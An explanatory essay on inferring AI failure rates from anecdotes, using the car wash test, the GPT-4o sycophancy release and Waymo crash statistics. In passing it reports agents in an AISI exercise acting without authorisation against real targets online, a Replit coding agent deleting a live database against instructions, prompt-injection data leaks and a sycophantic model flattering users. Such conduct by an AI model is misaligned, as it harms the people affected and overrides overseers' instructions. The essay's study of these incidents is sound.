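Screenshots on social media and most news stories show a chatbot's failure without the total number of answers it gave, which someone who recorded a week of its answers would know. To judge a system from such a case, a reader needs to find out how the case became public, how much the system had been used, whether the failure happens again, and how much harm another one could do. If the possible harm is grave, it makes sense to start with that question.

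### How the case became public

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A failure that affected one user in a million each week would have produced 500 cases a week. With 1.2 billion users, the same rate would produce 1,200. If one in a thousand of those 1,200 people posted a screenshot, the public would see more than one new example a week on average, even though the average user would encounter the failure only once in about 19,000 years.

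A reader who sees only the most popular screenshot of a failure can't tell whether the failure is rare or a thousand times as common, with people posting more than a thousand screenshots a week. Counting the screenshots helps only if the reader knows what share of failures people post, which depends on how funny or alarming the failures are. Few people would post a late fee that was £1 too high, however often it happened.

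A failure in a random sample is much better evidence. Suppose a system fails on either 5% or 0.1% of demands, and a tester who draws 20 demands at random sees exactly one failure. The chance of that result is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or 38%, at the higher rate and 20 × 0.001 × 0.999^19, or 2%, at the lower one. The result therefore favours the higher rate by about 19 to 1. The same comparison works for failures that come to light in other ways:

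| How the failure came to light | Chance if the rate is 5% | Chance if the rate is 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's first ordinary question failed | 5% | 0.1% | 50 to 1 |
| One of 20 random trials failed | 38% | 2% | 19 to 1 |
| A tester tried 500 random questions and mentioned only a failure | nearly 100% | 39% | 2.5 to 1 |
| One of millions of users posted a failure | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 to 1 |

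The ratio is lower in the second row than in the first because the 19 successes slightly favour the lower rate. In the third row, the tester would almost certainly have found a failure to report at the higher rate, and had a fair chance of finding one even at the lower rate. People who post failures seldom mention how many attempts came before, so it is worth asking them.

These ratios show how much the evidence should change a reader's view. The conclusion also depends on how likely each rate seemed beforehand, as in the example of the library's new reader.

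The reader should also check that the failure happened as described. A cropped screenshot may leave out an earlier message that told the chatbot to answer wrongly. The whole conversation, its date and the product's name are usually enough to start checking, and without them nobody can repeat the test properly.

### Looking for the exposure

Even a rough figure for how much a system is used can put a lower limit on its failure rate. Suppose a newspaper verifies 40 cases of wrong advice about refunds in one month, and the company states that its assistant handled no more than two million conversations in that time. The failure rate was at least one in 50,000. It could be far higher, because nobody knows how many customers followed wrong advice without noticing.

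The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did better than this in August 2026 by publishing both its incidents and the number of runs behind them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be roughly 4% to 14%.

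The runs were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The 8% also averages very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

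AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits. AISI writes that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It would be a mistake to apply the 8% to an office assistant with its filters on, and readers can see why because AISI published the conditions along with the counts.

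Most public cases end up in collections that have no such counts. The AI Incident Database groups news reports of the same event into a single record. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents and hazards (situations that could lead to harm). Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined the 126 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and related 72 of them to reliability. Of those 72, 29 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. Newspapers are much more likely to report a fatal crash than a wrong closing time, so we can't conclude that 40% of all AI failures hurt someone.

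Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, show that such percentages depend strongly on how cases become public. They collected 602 public reports of failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents and merged duplicates into 487 records. For each record, they noted how the case had become public and whether it had harmed a real person or organisation.

| How the case became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
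|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a failure | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same small share involving actual harm, the figure would have been 24%, even though agents would have been no safer.

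Autonomy may well be dangerous, but the registry can't show this because it doesn't include how often people used fully autonomous systems or assistants without trouble. In the records where a generative AI system itself took the action, 54% of cases involving fully autonomous systems caused harm, compared with 8% of those involving assistants. But nearly all of the assistant cases came from researchers looking for weaknesses. Among attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, 30 of 33 cases involving fully autonomous systems caused harm, as did 6 of 7 involving assistants.

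A few prolific publishers also shape the collection. In the same group of 336 records, 24% involve harm, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises this to 40%. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or to rank companies, since a company that openly discloses its weaknesses will have more entries than one that hides them. (They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.)

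The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests, because one well-documented record is enough to justify adding a test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent reads. None of those cases covers failures that happen without an attacker, such as an agent deleting files by mistake. The registry has 92 such failures, so a company that relied on InjecAgent alone would not be testing for a known danger.

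Medicine has long depended on reports like these. *Anecdotes as evidence* (Aronson, 2003) reports that about a third of the literature on adverse drug reactions in 2000 consisted of anecdotal reports. *Gold standards in pharmacovigilance* (Hauben and Aronson, 2007) notes that safety monitoring of drugs already on sale relies heavily on voluntary reports, which have many limitations.

Publicity encourages people to report failures, which limits what complaint counts can show. Suppose 100 customers a week get wrong advice from the billing assistant and 2% of them complain, so the company receives two complaints a week. Then a newspaper runs a story, 20% complain, and the company receives 20, although the assistant is failing as often as before. Some of the new complaints will concern advice from months earlier, so sorting them by the date of the failure instead of the complaint removes part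 of the surge. Judging random samples of conversations from before and after the story is a better way to tell whether the failure rate changed.

Some surges in complaints reflect real faults rather than publicity. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, the same day Anthropic made a change that sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

### Running it again

In early 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash to wash their car. In one version, the car wash is 50 metres away. Chatbots often recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a model that advised driving only if the person was already in the car and walking would be unsafe.

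The question is easy to repeat, and several people did so. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put it to 53 models through his company, Opper, which sells access to models from many developers. He gave them no other instructions and made them choose between walking and driving. He first ran each model once, and 11 chose to drive. He then ran every model ten more times.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
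|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Of the 11 models that passed the first round, six gave at least one wrong answer in the next ten runs. One of them, Perplexity's Sonar, was wrong all ten times. GLM-4.7 was wrong in the first round but right in six of the next ten runs. A screenshot of a single answer could have made any of these models look either sensible or foolish.

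The overall share of correct answers barely changed with repetition, from 21% in the first round to 20% in the second, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. Repetition mainly changed which models looked good. A model that answers correctly ten times out of ten could still have a failure rate of up to about 26%, so a perfect score does not establish that it is dependable on this question.

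Wunderlich also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. He concludes that only seven models did better than the average person. The comparison is shakier than that, since eight correct answers in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The human figure also comes from asking each person once, so it does not show whether the same people would get it wrong again. Still, it is a useful corrective to the idea that no human could make this mistake. (Some of the 10,000 may have clicked a button without reading carefully, which is also a way of failing.)

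The reasons models gave are worth reading too. In the first round, Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. A judge that looked only at the final choice would have marked this as a success.

Repeating a question exactly tests only one wording and one set of instructions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

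| Instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Details about the user, including the car and where it was parked | 30% |
| A requirement to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| That requirement and the details | 95% |
| All of these together | 100% |

The same model failed every time or not at all, depending on instructions that an ordinary user might never see. Jo began the study because the product InterviewMate had answered the question correctly. But a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the prompt it tested was not the one that had produced InterviewMate's original answer, so anyone checking a report about a product should test the product itself.

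Changing the question also matters, because a developer could fix a famous example without fixing the underlying weakness. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions in which distracting numbers hide an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered Wunderlich's question correctly every time, avoided the trap in only 44.5% of them. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided it in 54.8%.

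These figures do not measure how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues tried each question on another model while building the test and rewrote it to hide the trap better if that model spotted it too easily. The results show that the weakness extends well beyond car washes. Wu and colleagues also found that models failed more often when a question contained more distracting numbers, and that many models could state the missing fact when asked about it more directly. An engineer could use both findings to look for similar failures in a real product.

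Suppose a screenshot shows the library's assistant telling a reader to renew an e-book by bringing it to the desk. The staff repeat the question ten times in new conversations, and the assistant fails six times. They then vary the question and find that it also fails on audiobooks but not on printed books. Across both kinds of digital loan, it fails on about half of the renewal questions. These questions make up 0.4% of all those in the log, so the fault adds about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, or eight failures in a month with 4,000 questions. The staff found the fault through the screenshot, but they needed the repetitions, the variations and the log to find out how much it mattered.

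If none of the repetitions fails, the original report may still be true. A failure that occurs on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten attempts. The operator may also have fixed the fault since the report, which is another reason to record the date.

### When one case is enough

Medicine usually ranks anecdotes near the bottom of its scale of evidence, but Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a single well-documented case can prove that a drug caused harm. Doctors do not need a clinical trial to identify the source of a kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene, or of an infection when the identical organism turns up in a contaminated batch of the patient's treatment.

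If the stone contains only a little of the drug, the drug may have settled on an existing stone rather than caused a new one. Aronson and Hauben also accept that even definitive cases cannot show how common the harm is, and that measuring this would take separate studies.

A detailed log can show what caused an AI system's failure, much as a kidney stone made of a drug shows that the drug caused the stone. Suppose the log of a billing conversation shows that the assistant retrieved another customer's account and copied the balance into its reply. The company then knows how the disclosure happened and can repair the fault before calculating how often it occurs. Doctors sometimes strengthen the evidence that a drug caused a reaction by giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns, which they call rechallenge. Aronson and Hauben note that this is more convincing with a placebo for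 comparison. An engineer can do much the same by repeating the conversation with and without the suspected fault, preferably with invented customers.

A case can reveal a mechanism even if nobody was hurt. Kumar and colleagues' registry includes a June 2025 demonstration that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no documented harm to a customer. It also includes a July 2025 report that a coding agent on the Replit platform had deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Neither case provides a failure rate. But if the Replit report is accurate, written instructions did not reliably stop that agent, and anyone with a similar setup has good reason to remove the agent's permission to delete the database.

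A single verified disclosure refutes a developer's promise that its assistant never reveals account details. If the developer instead promises fewer than one disclosure in ten million conversations, what a disclosure shows depends on the number of conversations it was found among. A disclosure among a billion conversations is compatible with that promise, but if the promise were true, the chance of a disclosure in the first thousand conversations an auditor happened to check would be at most 0.01%.

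Sometimes the harm is too serious to wait for a failure rate before acting. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first security alert, although it needed days to work out how many had gone wrong. If pausing the billing assistant for a week would cost £20,000 and another disclosure would cost £2 million, the company should pause whenever the chance of another disclosure that week is above 1%. After a disclosure in the assistant's first month, it would be hard to argue that the chance was below 1%. The company also can't take back disclosed account details, but it can switch the assistant on again once the engineers have found and repaired the cause.

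The average of past losses can be a poor guide to the cost of another failure. Pan and colleagues point out that the severity of agents' failures often has a heavy tail, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost £10 and the other costs £1 million. The true average is about £1,010, but a company that has recorded 100 failures has about a 90% chance of having seen only £10 ones, and it would put the average at £10. When a £1 million failure does happen, the company should not exclude it from the average as an outlier.

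Acting on one case also carries risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A company that can pause a service for a week has an easier choice than a government writing a law, because the company can quickly reverse its decision if the alarm turns out to be false.

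### A warning that the tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well in the company's standard tests. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

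OpenAI went ahead with the update, beginning the release on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

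More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so flattery did not count as a failure however often it occurred. The A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences between answers, and people may well prefer an answer that flatters them. Such feedback was also an unreliable check because the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy back.

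None of the testers explicitly reported the problem, which was sycophancy. They were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Their unease was still useful because it suggested that the definition of failure was incomplete.

OpenAI has said that the release was "the wrong call" and that it will now block releases based on such judgments even when the A/B tests look good. That seems sensible for serious concerns, but in its account OpenAI does not say how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that proved harmless. This warning became famous because it was right. If testers have doubts about every release, their doubts can't help decide which to stop.

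OpenAI could have turned the unease into a test before the release. For example, it could have asked the testers to describe what bothered them, written 50 messages in which someone proposes a plainly bad plan, and sent each message to both the old and new versions. Judges who did not know which version had written which reply could have marked the 100 replies in a day or two. If the old version had endorsed 10 of the plans and the new one 30, chance would have been a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

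## A worked case: driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It publishes how many miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a failure rate in crashes per mile. They can also compare that rate with the crash rate of human drivers, a standard that most AI systems lack.

### From incident reports to a crash rate

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses these reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

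The researchers began with 1,692 records, but many were duplicates or updates, and only 977 separate incidents remained. They removed 239 because a person was driving, the incident happened off the public road, or there was no real crash, as when a car ran over small debris. They removed two more that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both, for a total of 159, or 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of the 89 the car had no human driver.

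Waymo's driverless cars covered 49.957 million miles in that period, so the rate is

64 / 49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, based on about 900,000 involvements over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both figures leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, and include crashes that someone else caused. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of Waymo's 64 crashes.

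The human crash rate counts a collision between two human drivers twice, once for each vehicle. Waymo explains on its safety page that this is the right comparison, because a collision between its car and someone else's counts once against its own miles. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes raises the 2022 United States rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

For 64 crashes, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% interval of 49.3 to 81.7. Dividing by the mileage gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, which is 60% to 76% below the human rate. The human rate itself has almost no chance variation, because it is based on so many crashes.

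### Which incidents count

The interval does not cover errors of judgement, and the result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents.

| Incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| A person would or might have reported it | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
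| A person would have reported it | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Counting all 372 incidents would be unfair to Waymo. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people generally have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues allowed for both differences by asking whether someone would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't belong to a well-known company.

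They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68% of the incidents they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". They conclude that their count is, if anything, too high. But there were 577 incidents marked "no", and 16% of those is about 92, whereas only about 72 of the 159 they counted showed no police involvement. If the same percentages applied to Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 incidents would have involved the police, and Waymo's rate would be 59% below the human one instead of 68%. (Police may also attend a minor bump because the car has no driver, which would make 83 too high.)

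### City by city

The overall figure averages four cities with very different mileages. The intervals here use the same Poisson method.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 0.75–1.56 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 1.01–2.30 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 0.43–2.53 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
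| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 0.44–13.0 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Austin's result means very little. Waymo's cars had 2 crashes there, and would have had 1.9 at the human rate. One fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher.

Waymo had fewer crashes than human drivers even after adjusting for the mix of cities. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, while human drivers drove about 43% of theirs there. If human drivers had split their miles among the cities as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

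Differences within each city are harder to remove. The human figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and the suburbs, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this difference because nobody has published the mileage on such roads.

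### Companies that did not publish their mileage

The other 70 crashes that a person might have reported involved Cruise (50), Amazon's Zoox (10) and other companies (10). No federal rule requires companies to disclose their mileage, and these companies published little or none of it, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate their crash rates.

Driverless cars had 41 of Cruise's 50 crashes. Their crash rate would have equalled the human rate if they had driven 10 million miles, and Waymo's if they had driven 32 million. The severity of the reported incidents doesn't settle which company's cars were safer. The researchers judged that a person might have reported 35% of Cruise's incidents and 18% of Waymo's, but that percentage falls when a company has more minor scrapes as well as when it has fewer serious crashes.

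Even for Waymo, the researchers could calculate only a driverless crash rate. Its other 25 crashes happened during supervised driving, for which Waymo does not publish comparable mileage.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

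The published figures imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with the 1,023 Waymo expected from human drivers, and 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58. With so few serious crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99%, even if the expected number is exactly right. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from about 95% to 90%.

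Waymo handles unreported human crashes differently from IIHS. It assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Its reported reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

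It also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes sense because busy streets are more dangerous, but it produces much higher human rates than IIHS's. All rates in this table are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo, to June 2026 | Human rate, IIHS | Human rate, Waymo | Reduction using IIHS's rate | Reduction using Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
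| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.95 | 58% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 1.27 | 6.71 | 47% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 50% | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 1.42 | 3.25 | 63% | 84% |

The comparison with IIHS's rate disadvantages Waymo, because Waymo's count includes every alleged injury but the human count includes only those the police recorded. Waymo still has a lower injury-crash rate in all four cities, whichever human rate is used. The size of the advantage is much less certain, especially in San Francisco, where unreported crashes explain only a small part of the gap between 1.27 and 6.71. Most of the rest probably comes from comparing different streets.

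Empty cars also affect the injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars.

Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, according to the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins. Waymo's comparison still excludes freeways, which is an important omission. The company also pools data from all versions of its software, which makes the estimate more precise but could hide a bad version. The human drivers in both studies include drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't by itself make a car safe.

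Waymo publishes the underlying data for anyone to download, but it has been less careful in its publicity. Waymo (2026) presented the estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury. But 841 is not a minimum, because the estimate would have been about 514 crashes without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

### Why deaths need far more miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles provide little evidence about them. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash about every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six by June 2026. A count of one would be convincing evidence of a lower rate, but a count of two would not, because a Poisson count that averages six is two or lower about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it does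 not report them separately.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to settle the question. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse would take

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. That is slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

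Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The 95% margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k of the count, which falls to 20% when k reaches 96. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would need more than 40 years, and longer still if its cars are safer than human drivers.

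Crashes of all kinds are much more common than fatal ones, which is why Teoh and colleagues could find a clear difference in 50 million miles. Applying that difference to deaths requires assuming that the cars avoid fatal crashes about as well as ordinary ones. The serious-injury figures make this plausible, but they do not replace a count of deaths.

### Whether the rate is falling

A growing fleet can have more crashes even as it becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles. Crashes per million miles were falling, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data.

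In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell 33%, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. Waymo's safety may well have improved, but this evidence is not enough to show it.

California's disengagement records from December 2017 to November 2019 allow a longer comparison, though the cars then had a person at the wheel. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) explains that 34 companies reported disengagements in that period and that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox tested extensively. Pan and colleagues fitted this model to each company's monthly counts:

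expected disengagements = miles × e^(α + βt)

Here t is the month, α sets the initial rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. Including the miles keeps a month from looking worse just because it had more testing. For Waymo, β was −0.021, which means the rate fell 38% over the 23 months from the first to the last.

After the correction for overdispersion, however, Waymo's 95% interval runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise, while the improvements at Cruise and Pony AI still hold. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

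A convincing trend may not predict how the next version will behave. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) fitted several models of improving reliability to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. According to the paper, even a model that has predicted well cannot support high confidence in the disengagement rate after the latest software change. If the change has made the cars much worse, the model's estimate will not reflect this until the next failure. In 2025, a Waymo update introduced a serious new fault.

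### A cat in San Francisco and a child in Santa Monica

When IIHS published its results, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, said that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles. Smart Cities Dive quotes him warning against overreactions to "a single viral video". He is right about the overall crash rate.

In autumn 2025, a Waymo car killed a well-loved neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* lists the death among the company's recent high-profile incidents. The death cannot have changed Waymo's injury rate, which counts only people. Neither IIHS nor Waymo estimates how often human drivers kill cats, so the case can't show whether Waymo's cars do so more or less often.

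On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes her running from behind a double-parked car, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and the child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo presented the reduced impact speed as evidence that its software improves safety.

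One more injury crash in 271.3 million miles would raise Waymo's rate from about 0.67 to 0.674 per million miles. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its data to December 2025, and again in its updates to March and June 2026. Crashes that injure pedestrians are rarer, but leaving out one of Waymo's seven would still raise the reduction only from 93% to about 94%.

The case raises the narrower question of whether the car was going too fast for a street full of schoolchildren. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later into how the cars behave around schools at such times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, is also studying the case. Answering the question with rates would require knowing how many miles Waymo and human drivers each drive near schools at drop-off, but neither published comparison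 separates those miles.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA began an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) shows that the agency had a single media report of the incident. The agency also knew that Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. It judged from this and its discussions with the company that there had probably been similar incidents.

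NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses to a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. In some cases a car stopped correctly, but the software then classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault. None of the incidents involved a collision, so the fault did not raise any crash rate.

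Even a few collisions would barely have changed Waymo's overall figure. If the fault had caused five injury crashes, the total would have risen from 182 to 187, and the company would still have reported a reduction of 82%.

A useful rate would divide illegal passes by encounters with stopped buses. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that meant 3,000 a week, and the number was similar in the autumn, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be one per 1,750 encounters. The true rate could be much higher, because many illegal passes never lead to a citation and the encounters may include buses that had not stopped.

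Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Austin's school district then asked it to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, at least until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo refused, and received its 20th citation in Austin on 1 December. At least eight of those 20 are not among the 12 that Waymo linked to the software fault. Asked about the investigation, the company cited its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That figure may be sound, but it does not measure how often the cars drive around stopped school buses, which was the district's complaint.

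NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January with a different cause. The car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Although the assistant made the mistake, it counts as a failure of the service, which includes its remote staff. Five other vehicles passed the bus, so human drivers do this too, but one incident cannot show how often they do.

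Waymo filed a recall of the faulty software in December 2025, covering 3,067 cars. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it had received no citations since March. This would be stronger evidence that the remedy worked if Waymo also published how many stopped buses its cars had met since then.

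### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing two incidents. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates them to 5 and 6 November 2026. In the first, three cars entered a closed construction zone, and in the second, one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Video of the second spread widely. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

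The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", although they had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The two judgements are compatible because neither IIHS nor Waymo included freeways in its comparison. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and that the new incidents came after its corrections.

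The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of the closed construction zones they encounter, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters without an incursion, by the rule of three. Miles driven on open freeway would not count towards the 300.
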